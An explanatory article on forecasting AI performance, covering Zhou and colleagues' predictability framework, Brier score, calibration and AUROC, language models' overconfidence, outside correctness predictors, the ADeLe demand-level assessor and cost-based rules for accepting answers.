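# Predicting AI at the level of single tasks and of the whole field: which forecasts are useful for what

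## What it means to predict an AI system, from one request to the whole field

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating in advance how well, how safely or at what cost AI systems will do a piece of work. The work may be a single request to a chatbot, a test not yet given to a new model, or whatever AI systems will be able to do several years from now. A software team deciding whether to trust one answer needs a probability for that answer within seconds, from a system it can already run, while a government planning for 2030 needs an estimate for systems that nobody has built and can wait months to get it.

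Separate lines of research addressed these needs. Software engineers and machine-learning researchers mostly extrapolated averages, such as a system's error rate, over short periods. People who forecast AI progress asked how many years it would take before machines could do a particular job. Zhou, Casares and colleagues put both into one framework in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), first posted in 2023 and later revised for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

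### The framework

An *instance* is one concrete question, request or job, such as the sum 712 + 123 or one car journey. A *system* is a model together with the settings and tools it runs with. The framework also includes the *user*, because the same answer can help one person but not another. The forecaster tries to predict a *validity indicator*, which is any measurable outcome that matters to someone, such as correctness, safety, fairness, energy use or response time. *Lead time* is how far ahead the forecast reaches; Zhou and colleagues call it the prediction horizon.

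With these pieces they define the unpredictability Q of a situation:

Q = min over p̂ in F(b) of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

In the formula, a predictor p̂ takes an instance i, a system s and a user u and gives a probability for the validity indicator V. The system then runs, and the actual outcome is v. The scoring rule S turns the gap between forecast and outcome into a loss, and E averages that loss over the instances, systems and users that come up in practice. The minimum is taken over a family of predictors F(b), where the budget b limits data, computing power or the number of input features. Unpredictability is therefore the lowest average loss achievable within that budget. For forecasts about a later date, V becomes the outcome at time t + h, and the predictor may use the whole history up to t, including earlier outputs and how they turned out.

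Calling a system predictable or unpredictable therefore requires saying for which requests and to whom. Zhou and colleagues give the example of one model, GPT-5 with no memory between requests, and one user, Alice. Q is then the difficulty of forecasting success on the kinds of requests Alice makes, and it may be quite different for another user. Q can also fall without any change in the model if somebody finds a better feature or method for forecasting.

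### Six cars with the same average

The framework's main example is six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F. Each has the same expected validity, 62.5%, which one can think of as the share of journeys it completes safely. Zhou and colleagues chart each car's record against how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. For A, a logistic function (an S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability) predicts the failures well from bends alone. For B, it does so from fog alone. For C and D, the forecaster needs both features. E and F show no pattern that a simple curve in bends and fog could capture, and their failures may have no pattern at all.

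In the formula, a budget of one feature makes Q low for A and B, and a budget of two lowers it for C and D, but neither budget lowers it much for E and F. An operator can use A only on the roads where it works. Zhou and colleagues call such a region the validity envelope, the largest set of conditions in which expected validity stays above one chosen level and the forecasting loss stays below another. The operator of F can either accept failures on more than a third of journeys or not use the car.

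The example comes from *Not a Number* (2022), by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, who also found a real case. They studied 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019, on 99 simple tasks in which the agent had to reach a reward in an open simulated arena. Two of the agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes and failures followed no clear pattern across size and distance. Burnell and colleagues therefore suggest that Juohmaru might be the better one to deploy.

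Predictions of this kind can come from people, from the system itself through its stated confidence, or from an *assessor*, a separate model that predicts whether a given system will succeed on a given instance. A prediction is *anticipative* if it is made before the system runs, and *reactive* if it is made afterwards using the output, as in a content filter. One design can mix the two. *Predictability in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Martí-Pérez, 2025) describes a project with the carmaker Renault to forecast how well a traffic-sign detector will do on each camera frame before the detector processes it, using weather, visibility, image blur and similar signals. But the listed inputs also include the detector's own confidence, which exists only once the detector has run. That part of the design is reactive, so it would not avoid having to run the detector.

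### How fine and how far ahead

A forecast's *granularity* is how much it covers: one instance, a batch of instances, a system, a class of systems, or the whole field. Fine forecasts are often short-range and coarse ones long-range, but not always. Zhou and colleagues work through ten examples, and an earlier version of their paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives each one a lead time. In one example, a company that screens prompts to a public chatbot wants to know whether a particular prompt will draw an unsafe reply, and the lead time is close to zero. In another, a company about to pay for a very expensive training run wants to predict the accuracy of a whole class of language models across a collection of tasks, well before any of those models exists.

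Two of the other examples break the pattern because they are fine-grained but long-range. In one, someone asks a language model to write a marketing speech from an outline, and the aim is to predict how many people in the audience will buy the product over several months. In the other, scientists follow one person's requests to a chatbot and try to forecast how dependent on it that person will become. A forecast can also be coarse and short-range, such as a forecast of tomorrow's average score for a system already in service.

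The distinction matters because the difficulties have different sources. The marketing forecast is hard mostly because other things influence sales over the intervening months, and forecasting for a hundred speeches at once does not shorten that period. Zhou and colleagues take most of their examples from single uses of a system, on the ground that progress there "can be translated into immediate benefits". That is plausible for prompt screening, but nobody can check the forecast for the marketing speech, or train a better predictor on the result, until the sales figures are in. Immediate benefits therefore seem to depend at least as much on a short lead time as on fine granularity.

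### Scoring a forecast

Comparing forecasts takes a measure of how good they are, and three measures are common. They can disagree about the same forecaster.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

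*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 80% of the requests given an 80% forecast should succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration in the usual way, by sorting forecasts into bins, taking the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

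*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. A predictor with no skill scores 0.5, and one that ranks perfectly scores 1. Ties count as half, as *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) states. This convention matters when a forecaster uses only a few different numbers.

Suppose a system handles ten requests, five easy and five hard. It succeeds on four of the easy ones and two of the hard ones. Ruth knows only the overall success rate, so she gives every request a 60% chance of success. Omar can tell easy requests from hard ones, and gives the easy ones 80% and the hard ones 40%. Lena can tell them apart just as well but is too optimistic, and gives them 95% and 75%.

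| Forecaster | Forecasts (easy, hard) | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60%, 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Omar | 80%, 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Lena | 95%, 75% | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.27 |

Ruth's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help in choosing which answers to check. Lena ranks the requests as well as Omar does, yet her Brier score is worse than Ruth's. Lena's forecasts are better than Ruth's for sorting requests but worse for setting a price or an insurance reserve.

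This is a practical problem in work on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a small agent to state better-calibrated confidence. Its mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while the success rate per step was 0.057. Much of the improvement in Brier score came from the agent learning that it usually fails. At this success rate, replacing a constant forecast of 47.5% with a constant 5.7% would improve the Brier score from about 0.23 to about 0.05, with no ability to tell one step from another. Early in each task, where base rates cannot help, AUROC rose modestly, by 0.05 to 0.10. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar split among newer models on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. Calibration had improved noticeably, but the ability to separate successes from failures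 had not, and in some of the most recent models it had got worse.

### The loss that no forecaster can remove

Even a perfect forecaster has a Brier score above zero if the outcome is partly random. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of succeeding on a request, and the forecaster knows this. The loss is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the system succeeds and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if it fails, so the average loss is 0.21. In general, the average loss for a known chance p is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. Statisticians call this irreducible uncertainty *aleatoric*, and uncertainty that more information or a better method could remove *epistemic*.

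A forecaster who knows only the 62.5% average will score about 0.234 on each of the six cars. If bends determined the outcome of each of A's journeys, a forecaster with a map could lower that score to zero. If F had the same 62.5% chance on every journey, whatever the road and the weather, 0.234 would be the best achievable score, even with more data.

Real agents fall in between. Burnell and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting success for the Animal-AI agents, and Zhou and colleagues report the Brier scores. Always predicting the more common outcome with certainty scored 0.453. Predicting the overall success rate each time scored 0.248, and predicting each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. A model that also used the size, distance and position of the reward scored 0.154, and adding all the other recorded features lowered this only to 0.148. Most of the improvement over the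 overall success rate therefore came from knowing which agent was running, rather than from knowing the task. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the remaining 0.148 was due to chance and how much to patterns the model missed.

Running the same instance again gives a more direct estimate of the random part. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of GAIA and of a customer-service test called τ-bench. Where the provider allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. Results still varied because of small differences in computer arithmetic and server load, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Their consistency measure for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 when all runs agree and 0 at an even split. Since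 (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), subtracting the consistency from one and dividing by four gives p(1 − p), the floor for the Brier score. A task that an agent solves 70% of the time has a consistency of 0.16 and, again, a floor of 0.21. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but low consistency does limit the accuracy of any forecast made before the run. A reactive forecast can do better because it can use the output of that particular run.

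### Predicting success without predicting the output

None of these forecasts requires knowing exactly what the system will do. Zhou and colleagues separate the *base problem*, which the AI system has to solve, from the *alt problem* of forecasting whether it will solve it. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot foresee every turn and touch of the brakes, since these depend on other drivers. The passenger only needs to predict whether the car will arrive safely, which is a much smaller question. For creative work, an exact forecast of the output would defeat the purpose, because a client who orders a marketing speech wants the text to be surprising but its quality to be predictable.

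A system's output can also be perfectly predictable when its success is not. For example, a program meant to route customer complaints to one of five departments might send every complaint to the same one, which is the right place for 15% of them. Anyone can predict what it will do, but predicting which complaints it gets right requires working out where each complaint belongs, which is the original problem. Simple and transparent systems are therefore not automatically predictable in the sense that matters here. Predictable systems are not automatically good either, since a router that is always wrong is as easy to forecast as one that is always right. Zhou and colleagues accept this and look for a balance between validity and predictability.

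Two of their figures for the example are too low by their own definition. They define a router's predictability as the probability that the best predictor correctly anticipates success or failure, and give 0.20 for a router that picks departments at random. That figure should be at least 0.80, because a forecaster who said "failure" every time would be right about four complaints in five. Their 0.70 for the constant router should similarly be at least 0.85. A forecaster can thus achieve high accuracy just by always predicting the more common outcome. The best forecast for the random router is a 20% chance of success on every complaint, which gives a Brier score of 0.16, all of it irreducible, and an AUROC of 0.5.

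A forecast can score well without being useful. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993), a paper on weather forecasting, distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happens, from its value, which is how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. The value depends on their circumstances, including what it costs them to change plans while later and better forecasts are still to come. Millner and Heyen (2017) show this with the example of an aid organiser preparing for a hurricane. By this standard, a forecast of AI is useful if it improves somebody's decision. Knowing that a car completes 62.5% of its journeys doesn't help a passenger choose between two roads tonight, though it may be all that the fleet's insurer needs.

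## Predicting whether a system will succeed on one request

Anyone who gives a chatbot a task has made a rough forecast that it will succeed, based mostly on how hard the task looks to them. Asking the system how confident it is might give a better forecast. Its stated confidence comes from the same model that does the task, usually after it has answered. A better forecast might also come from an assessor that has learned from the system's successes and failures on other requests.

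### People's guesses

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2023) turned this kind of guessing into an online game, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*. Players read a question, such as what the capital of France is, and enter the probability that GPT-4 answered it correctly. The game scores them by log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. Entering 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69 per question. A forecast of 99% gives a loss of only 0.01 if GPT-4 answered correctly, but 4.6 if it didn't.

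The players of Carlini's game predicted badly. The results page lists their average loss on each of 28 questions, and it was below 0.69, the loss from answering 50%, on only two: the capital of France and an integration by parts. The average over all 28 was 1.40, about what a player would score by giving the actual outcome a 25% chance each time. On the question about finding the best move in tic-tac-toe, the average loss was 2.22.

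People may do better than this on everyday requests. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a minority of very confident players who were wrong can dominate the average. Carlini also asks readers to send in questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, and if he chose the original 28 for the same reason, they are harder to predict than most chatbot requests. The game covers GPT-4 as of its launch in March 2023, and Carlini warns players that later models probably behave very differently.

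Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied more systematically whether models make mistakes where people expect them. They tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a conference schedule. For each kind of task, they found a measure that tracked how hard people thought an example was, such as the number of carries in an addition or letters in an anagram. They then used a survey to convert these measures to one scale, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scores 97.

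Models got fewer answers right as the difficulty people expected rose, and the correlations were high almost everywhere. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers and answers "3913 + 92 =" correctly, but fails on "Add 3913 and 92". Somebody who forecasts from apparent difficulty will therefore get the general trend right but be too confident about easy requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused this pattern by adding harder material to the training data and by penalising answers that sound unsure.

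In a second survey, participants read a question together with a model's output and judged whether the output was correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as hard. They were reliable only on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where checking an answer takes little effort. Most participants were not experts, and the models came before *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. The study is therefore evidence about the chatbots of 2023, though non-experts still have difficulty checking an expert's answer.

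More recent studies compare the questions that people get wrong with those that models get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) did this for 200 Dutch word puzzles, with three human judgments on each. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three judgments got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right, so human difficulty helped predict whether it would succeed. Human difficulty was a poor reason to expect failure from the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three judgments got wrong. The researchers looked through these puzzles and found no single cause. Models also fail on some questions that most people get right. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

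### The system's own confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for a percentage, either along with the answer or in a second request. Another is to show the model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". This takes little extra computing but requires access to the model's internal probabilities. A third way is to run the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree, which multiplies the computing required. All three usually require running the system first, so they do not save the computing used in that run.

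Models' stated confidence is usually too high. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) tested commercially available models on a range of tasks and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. Reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates than the others. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared earlier models with a human sample. The people thought they were right 70% of the time and overestimated their accuracy by only 4 percentage points. When unsure, they were slightly underconfident, getting 54% right when they said 50%. The models' overconfidence, by contrast, grew as their stated confidence fell. A user who takes "I'm only 60% sure" from such a model as a sign of caution could therefore be more misled than one who is told "I'm certain".

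Models are overconfident partly because they are rating their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same kinds of answer when they came from the model or from a user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user had supplied them but as high as 60% when the model had. Presenting a model's answer as someone else's might therefore make its confidence more realistic. But lowering confidence in all answers would not by itself separate right ones from wrong ones.

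Calibration also depends on the format of the question. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models became much better calibrated when the question came with a list of possible answers, while smaller models still struggled to estimate their uncertainty. Good calibration on a multiple-choice test may therefore not carry over to open questions. Asking the model about something other than its confidence helps little. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate, among other things, the effort a question took and their own ability to answer it. On its standard set of tasks, after controlling for prompt and response length, effort did about as well as confidence, and no single rating raised R² (the share of variation in correctness that a statistical model explains) by more than about 0.02.

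### Does a system know itself better than an outsider does?

Asking a system about its own answer makes most sense if it has some information that other systems lack about whether the answer is right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's successes on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects.

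In one version of the experiment, the predictor saw only the question. Llama correctly predicted its own success or failure 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted Llama's 78.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama has no inside knowledge. This is weak evidence, though, because two predictors with no skill would also have tied. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been just as accurate as either model.

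When the predictor also saw the answer, Qwen predicted both its own successes and Llama's better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen, which scores 83.5% on the test, knowing more of the right answers. If so, judging an answer depends more on knowing the subject than on having produced the answer.

They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models, and called the result a generalized correctness model. It takes the question, the answer and the name of the model that gave the answer, and returns a probability that the answer is right. The table compares its predictions with the "yes" probabilities that three models gave for their own answers on MMLU. Its training data included results from Llama3-70B but none from the other two.

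| Model to forecast | AUROC, own confidence | AUROC, outside predictor | Calibration error, own confidence | Calibration error, outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Llama3-70B's own confidence predicted which of its answers were correct only slightly better than chance, while that of Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model, did so almost as well as the outside predictor. The outside predictor's advantage therefore varies a lot between models, and it might be small for the strongest systems of late 2026, which Xiao and colleagues did not test. The outside predictor also beat a copy of Qwen3-8B trained to predict only its own success, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835, though some of that gain could come from training on about eight times as many graded answers.

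Running the outside predictor takes about an eighth of a second per answer. Training it is the larger burden, because it needs roughly 10,000 graded answers for each model. Its probabilities become less reliable when the subject changes. When Xiao and colleagues moved it from MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it still ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error rose to 0.105. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031. A company using such a predictor on a new kind of work could probably trust its ranking of answers before it could trust the percentages.

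Labelling long outputs, such as summaries or translations, as simply correct or incorrect is often too crude. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, instead predict a quality score between 0 and 1, with a range that should contain the true score 95% of the time. They fit a simple statistical model to past scores, using signals such as the language model's stated confidence or the agreement between its repeated outputs. As few as 16 graded examples were enough for useful predictions. Asking a language model to predict the score directly, with examples in the prompt, gave inconsistent results. So even a poorly calibrated signal can be useful once someone has checked it against a few outcomes.

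### ADeLe: forecasting from what a request demands

The predictors described so far either require the text of an answer or provide no explanation for their predictions. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe an assessor that needs only the question and uses a short list of numbers that people can interpret. They named their collection of labelled test questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", and the name now also refers to the method.

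The method starts with 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. The amount of work matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one. A 19th number, called unguessability, is the chance that a guess would fail, for example 75% for a question with four options.

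Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and beyond, and a given level should mean roughly the same on all of them. Each step up cuts the share of people who can answer by about a factor of ten. About one person in 100 can answer a level 3 question, and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. Formally, a question is at level *l* if at least 95% of random groups of 10^*l* people would contain somebody who answers it correctly. Zhou and colleagues say to take the highest such *l*, but they must mean the lowest, because a larger group is always more likely to contain a solver. By this definition, between about 0.3% and 3% of people can answer a level 3 question. However, the levels come from written descriptions, and Zhou and colleagues leave checking them against the real shares to future work.

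GPT-4o then labelled the questions. For each scale, it read the question alongside a rubric with a description of every level and three examples, and picked a level. This gave 289,944 labels for 16,108 questions. Five of the authors rated a sample of 50 questions per scale and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 normally counts as good. Rating 50 questions on one scale took a person 30 to 60 minutes, so labelling one question on all 18 scales by hand would take about 11 to 22 minutes.

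A stronger model is not necessarily a better labeller. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked language models to rate questions from a large reading and writing test and compared the ratings with the difficulty established by test data. All the models struggled with the hard questions, and GPT 5.4, the most advanced of them, tended to underestimate difficulty. ADeLe's detailed rubrics may protect it from this problem. Zhou and colleagues got similar results with DeepSeek-V3 as the labeller and moderately worse ones with a small Llama model, but they did not try a labeller much stronger than GPT-4o.

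The next step is to measure each system's abilities. A model's ability in natural science, for example, is the level of natural-science demand at which its success rate falls to 50%. To find that level, one fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level, using only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the natural-science demand. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 and answers 62% of these questions correctly. If the test repeated its level 5 questions many times, the percentage correct would drop below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3.

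The forecasts come from a random forest, a standard statistical method that averages the estimates of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by a series of tests on their demand levels. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each model on that model's successes and failures. The forest uses the 19 numbers for a new question to estimate the probability that the model will succeed, without running it.

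### One request, worked through

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems. In an invented example of the same style, a baker makes 48 rolls, sells half before noon and a third of the rest afterwards, and wants to know how many are left. Zhou and colleagues give the typical demands of a GSM8K problem as 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning and 0 for inductive reasoning, with low levels for everything else.

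The system is DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, and its abilities on the same three scales are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. Each is more than two levels above what the problem demands, so one should expect it to answer 16. To turn this into a probability, the model's random forest would pass the 19 numbers down each of its trees. One tree might first test whether the quantitative demand is above 3, then whether the question needs much science, and reach a group of past questions with similar demands. The tree's estimate is the share of those questions that the model answered correctly, and the forecast is the average of all the trees' estimates.

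The model does solve 90.5% of GSM8K. On the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems whose demands reach 4 or 5, it solves 13.3%. The comparison also shows when a weakness would matter. If the model's quantitative ability were 3 instead of 4.5, it would do nearly as well on the baker's rolls, but at 1 it would usually fail. High reasoning ability is not enough by itself. Although GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, demands less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems, the model does slightly worse on it because it also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

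This comparison of abilities with demands is the easiest part of ADeLe to follow, but the published accuracy figures come instead from the random forests, which do not take the ability profile as an input.

### How good the forecasts are

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models, using 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. The models all date from January 2025 or earlier. Six came from OpenAI, ranging from the very weak Babbage-002 to the reasoning model o1, five were Llama models from Meta, and four were small reasoning models from DeepSeek. The researchers started with 21,996 questions and removed any that looked unclear or wrongly marked, or on which two language models disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. The results therefore apply to questions with clear answers, which are easier to forecast than much of what people ask in practice.

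They made the test progressively harder. In the easiest version, the assessor had trained on other questions from the same tasks. In the next, it had never seen the task, and in the hardest, it had seen nothing from the benchmark. An earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), gives the results for each model, and the table shows some of them. The overall averages, which are the same in the 2026 version, give more weight to models with higher accuracy.

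| Model | Reasoning model? | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | No | 41% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | No | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
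| o1 | Yes | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Weighted average of all 15 | | | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The probabilities were also well calibrated, with an average error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

Two other assessors held up less well on new benchmarks. One, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that learned to predict success directly from the text of the question, did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. The other, which used averages of numerical codes for the words in the question, fell from 0.81 to 0.48. It scored 0.40 for GPT-4o, so it tended to rank failures above successes. It had presumably learned which topics went with success in the familiar benchmarks, and the pattern reversed in the new ones. Demand levels hold up better because a level 4 reasoning problem is hard in any subject.

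Training a forest takes about four seconds on a laptop, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama assessor. However, GPT-4o still has to label each new request, one rubric at a time, with written reasoning for each. For a short question, this may cost more than asking the system and checking the answer. The method makes more sense when running the system is expensive or a failure would do harm, and people can use the forecast to decide whether to run it. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models' scores are, compares assessors for that purpose.

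### The "88% accuracy" figure

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web article about the research, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 88% figure is almost certainly an AUROC, because the two models' AUROCs on familiar tasks are 0.882 and 0.870 and the main results contain no matching percentage of correct forecasts.

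AUROC measures how well the assessor ranks questions, so 0.88 doesn't mean 88% of its forecasts are right. A forecaster with no skill at ranking who always predicted success would be right 71% of the time for GPT-4o and 84% for o1.

The article also attributes the figure to the wrong test. The AUROCs for the two models are 0.852 and 0.843 on new tasks, and 0.826 and 0.818 on new benchmarks. These are still good results, but they come from two of the most predictable models in the study. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict with all three kinds of assessor, which may be partly because the researchers dropped questions on which GPT-4o's answer was hard to grade.

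### Why skill falls on new benchmarks and for reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the decline on new benchmarks. The first is that 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands. Many combinations hardly occur in the training data, and removing a benchmark can remove the only examples of one. ChemLLMBench, for instance, requires specialised chemical knowledge that little else in the collection does. A forest trained without such questions has to base its predictions on the most similar ones in its training data. Zhou and colleagues expect that better coverage would make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but they have not shown this.

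The second reason is a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still answer many level 5 questions correctly, and some of their estimated abilities lie above 5, where the researchers had to extrapolate. If a model rarely fails, the assessor has few failures to learn from, and the scale doesn't distinguish a question just within the model's reach from one far beyond it. Models have improved greatly since these tests, so the problem is probably worse now for any assessor that still uses the original questions.

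This second reason doesn't fully explain the results, however, because the drop has more to do with whether a model is a reasoning model than with how strong it is. AUROC fell by 0.14 for both o1 and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, but by only 0.06 for GPT-4o. The DeepSeek model got 44% of the questions wrong, so its assessor had plenty of failures to learn from. Yet the DeepSeek model's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.68, the lowest of all 15 models and lower even than that of Babbage-002, which answers only a tenth of the questions correctly.

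Randomness could account for a small part of this. The researchers turned off randomness in the other models' choice of words but left some on for the reasoning models, as their developers require or recommend. But the reasoning models had the same randomness on familiar tasks, where their assessors did nearly as well as the others. A more likely explanation is that long reasoning changes which demands matter, and that this change differs between kinds of question. A model that can check its own steps may overcome a high logical demand in a mathematics problem but gain little from the same reasoning in a chemistry question that depends on a fact it doesn't know. An assessor trained on one kind of question would then misjudge the other. Nobody has tested this directly, and doing so would require results from more benchmarks and from current reasoning models.

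On new benchmarks, the assessor's calibration error for o1 was only 0.015. It could predict fairly well how many questions o1 would get right, even though it had become much worse at predicting which ones.

### Agents and long tasks

Much less is known about forecasting for agents, which may use tools and take hundreds of steps. ADeLe's questions are short, and a program can check the answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that only a modest number of benchmarks test anything like an agent's work. The scales leave out navigation. The scale closest to task length measures the amount of work, and it rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. It doesn't account for the chance that a website might be down or a file the agent needs might be missing, because neither problem can be seen from the request.

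Small errors in a forecast also matter more over many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to 61%. An assessor needs hundreds of graded steps of the same kind to tell these two rates apart. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so multiplying the chances for each step can be far too pessimistic. It is probably better to forecast from the results of whole tasks, but these are slow and expensive to collect.

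An agent can update its confidence as it works, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that poor calibration is particularly evident in agents, which must keep deciding whether to act, gather more evidence, check a result or ask for help. Overconfidence does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot that gives one wrong answer, because the agent skips the check that would have caught the error and builds on it. The results of Rabanser and colleagues on GAIA suggest that better calibration alone would not solve this problem.

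Variation between runs can also be extreme. *Beyond accuracy* reports a test of 12 models for automating medical assessment, with three runs each. Most were highly accurate whenever they finished the job, but several that were flawless on one run failed completely on another. The request was the same each time, so an assessor that looked only at the request could not have predicted which runs would fail.

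## Using single-request forecasts to reject, route and budget

An operator can use a request's probability of success to make three kinds of decision, all with the same arithmetic. The simplest is to reject the request, or hand it to a person, when the probability is too low. An operator with several models can send the request to a cheap one that will probably get it right, and an operator with a reasoning model can decide how much reasoning to pay for.

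### When to accept an answer

Suppose a correct answer brings a benefit B, an error costs C, and a rejected request brings nothing. If the chance of success is p, accepting brings pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is above zero when

p > C / (B + C)

With B = 1 and C = 9, the threshold for accepting a request is 90%. If a system is right 80% of the time and the operator accepts every request, the average result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 per request. Now suppose an assessor sorts the requests into two equal halves, with success rates of 95% and 65%, and the operator accepts only the first half. Each accepted request brings 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, or 0.25 per request received. An operator who knew only the 80% figure would have rejected everything, for a result of 0, so the assessor adds 0.25 per request. Comparing it with accepting everything would overstate the gain as 1.25.

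If an error costs less than about 1.9 times the benefit, even the 65% half is worth accepting. If it costs more than 19 times the benefit, even the 95% half is not worth accepting. In both cases the same assessor is worth nothing, because the operator would make the same decision using the overall average.

The rule also depends on the probabilities being well calibrated near the threshold. If requests that the assessor gives a 95% chance of success actually succeed 85% of the time, the operator loses 0.5 on average for each one it accepts. The operator can check for this by grading a sample of the accepted answers, and move the threshold if too many are wrong.

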